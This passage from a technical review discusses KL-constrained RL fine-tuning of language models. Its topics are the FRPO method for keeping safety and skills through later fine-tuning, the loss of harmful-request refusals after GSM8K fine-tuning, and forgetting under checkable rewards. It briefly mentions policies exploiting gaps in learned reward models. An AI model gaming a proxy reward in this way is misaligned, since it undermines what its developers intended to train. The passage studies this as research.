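A policy can also move after RLHF, when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, study how far such fine-tuning moves a model and how to preserve its earlier training. They centre their KL ball on the post-RLHF model.

Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, were first trained to handle harmful requests safely. Each was then fine-tuned without a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The runs differed in learning rate, in the number of passes through the data, and in whether all the weights were trained or only small added matrices (LoRA). Both safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL grew, though less for larger models. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model at about 0.3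 nats per token. In a further test with 48 settings and two datasets, most runs ended with a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token.

A model stops being useful at a KL of roughly 0.3 nats per token. Safety scores had already fallen at smaller KLs, so 0.3 is not a safe limit. It is also large compared with the earlier bounds, because it amounts to 60 nats over a 200-token response.

Their method, FRPO, trains the policy to have a high reward even after the worst change within a KL ball of radius ρ. By the entropy inequality, the lowest expected reward in the ball is the largest value, over all positive λ, of

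−λ ln E[exp(−r/λ)] − λρ.

The first term is the entropic risk that Hahami and colleagues used for uncertain rewards, but here the adversary changes the policy, not the reward. For small ρ, the lowest reward is about the mean minus √(2ρ · variance), so the method favours consistent rewards.

Suppose every response from one policy scores 0.8, while another policy scores 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average, 0.9, but fine-tuning that moves it by 0.3 nats could reduce that average to 0.61, while the first would stay at 0.8. With λ = 0.2, their entropic risks are 0.80 and 0.45, so FRPO would prefer the first.

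In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on code. They compared ordinary GRPO with seven values of λ, of which three appear here:

| Method | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

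The best setting preserved 22 points more accuracy than GRPO, with almost the same coding score. Choosing the best of seven values on the same test somewhat overstates the method's advantage, but all seven had higher averages than GRPO. In the safety experiments, models trained with FRPO continued to refuse harmful requests more often after fine-tuning than GRPO models did, and learned the new mathematics task about equally well.

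The theory's prediction of λ is less convincing. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate the best λ as the reward's standard deviation divided by √(2ρ). With a standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, this gives 0.09 to 0.35, which includes their best safety setting of 0.2. In the derivation, however, ρ is the KL of a whole response, while they used the KL per token. With the whole-response KL, the formula would give 0.006 to 0.025 for 200-token responses. The experiments support FRPO as a training method, but not the claim that it optimises the worst case over the measured ball.

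### Rewards that a program can check

The main reason for a KL penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers, and practice is divided. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. ProRL, a recipe for very long training runs, keeps it but periodically resets the reference. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites large-scale recipes of both kinds, with DeepSeek-R1 among those that keep the penalty. In its experiments on mathematics, a smaller penalty gave higher and more stable accuracy. But the reference in those experiments was a sharpened version of the base model, and training towards it alone was unstable, so the result is weaker evidence about an ordinary KL penalty.

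Zhang and colleagues also update the reference periodically. Their method reached 52% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and outperformed DAPO by up to six points on AIME problems. It also changed the weighting and clipping of the density ratios, so we can't attribute the gain to the moving reference alone.

A more flexible constraint uses the initial model as an editor. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the initial model corrects only what is wrong in each response. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the policy also trains to imitate it. On dialogue and coding tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, a fixed KL penalty made the reward level off, and removing the penalty led to a sudden collapse. With the editor, reward and KL both kept rising. The higher reward is good evidence of improvement on code,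 where tests supplied the reward. On dialogue, the reward came from a learned model, so a higher score could partly reflect that model's errors.

Even when rewards are checkable, forgetting is a reason to limit the radius. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than GRPO at the same accuracy on the new task, even though GRPO had no KL penalty. The KL on the new task, in the reversed direction KL(π₀‖π), predicted forgetting across methods. A quadratic function of this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% for language models.

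In the image task, supervised training on labels constructed to reach full accuracy with the least KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the initial policy because it learns from responses the policy already gives. A comment in the forum thread *ProRL is a pretty hard counter* makes the same point and adds that enough training could still create new behaviour.

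A penalty can also stabilise the optimisation. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty helped when the training responses came from much older versions of the policy.

Better reward checks justify a larger radius, but only for the behaviour they check. If a program grades answers perfectly, extra KL can't create a gap between the proxy reward and correctness. But the program checks only correctness, and in Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on GSM8K made models less safe even without a reward model to exploit. Reaching a high reward also rarely requires a large radius. A policy that starts with a success rate of one in 1,000 can become fully correct at 6.9 nats, so a run that ends much further from the initial policy has also changed in ways that correctness did not require.
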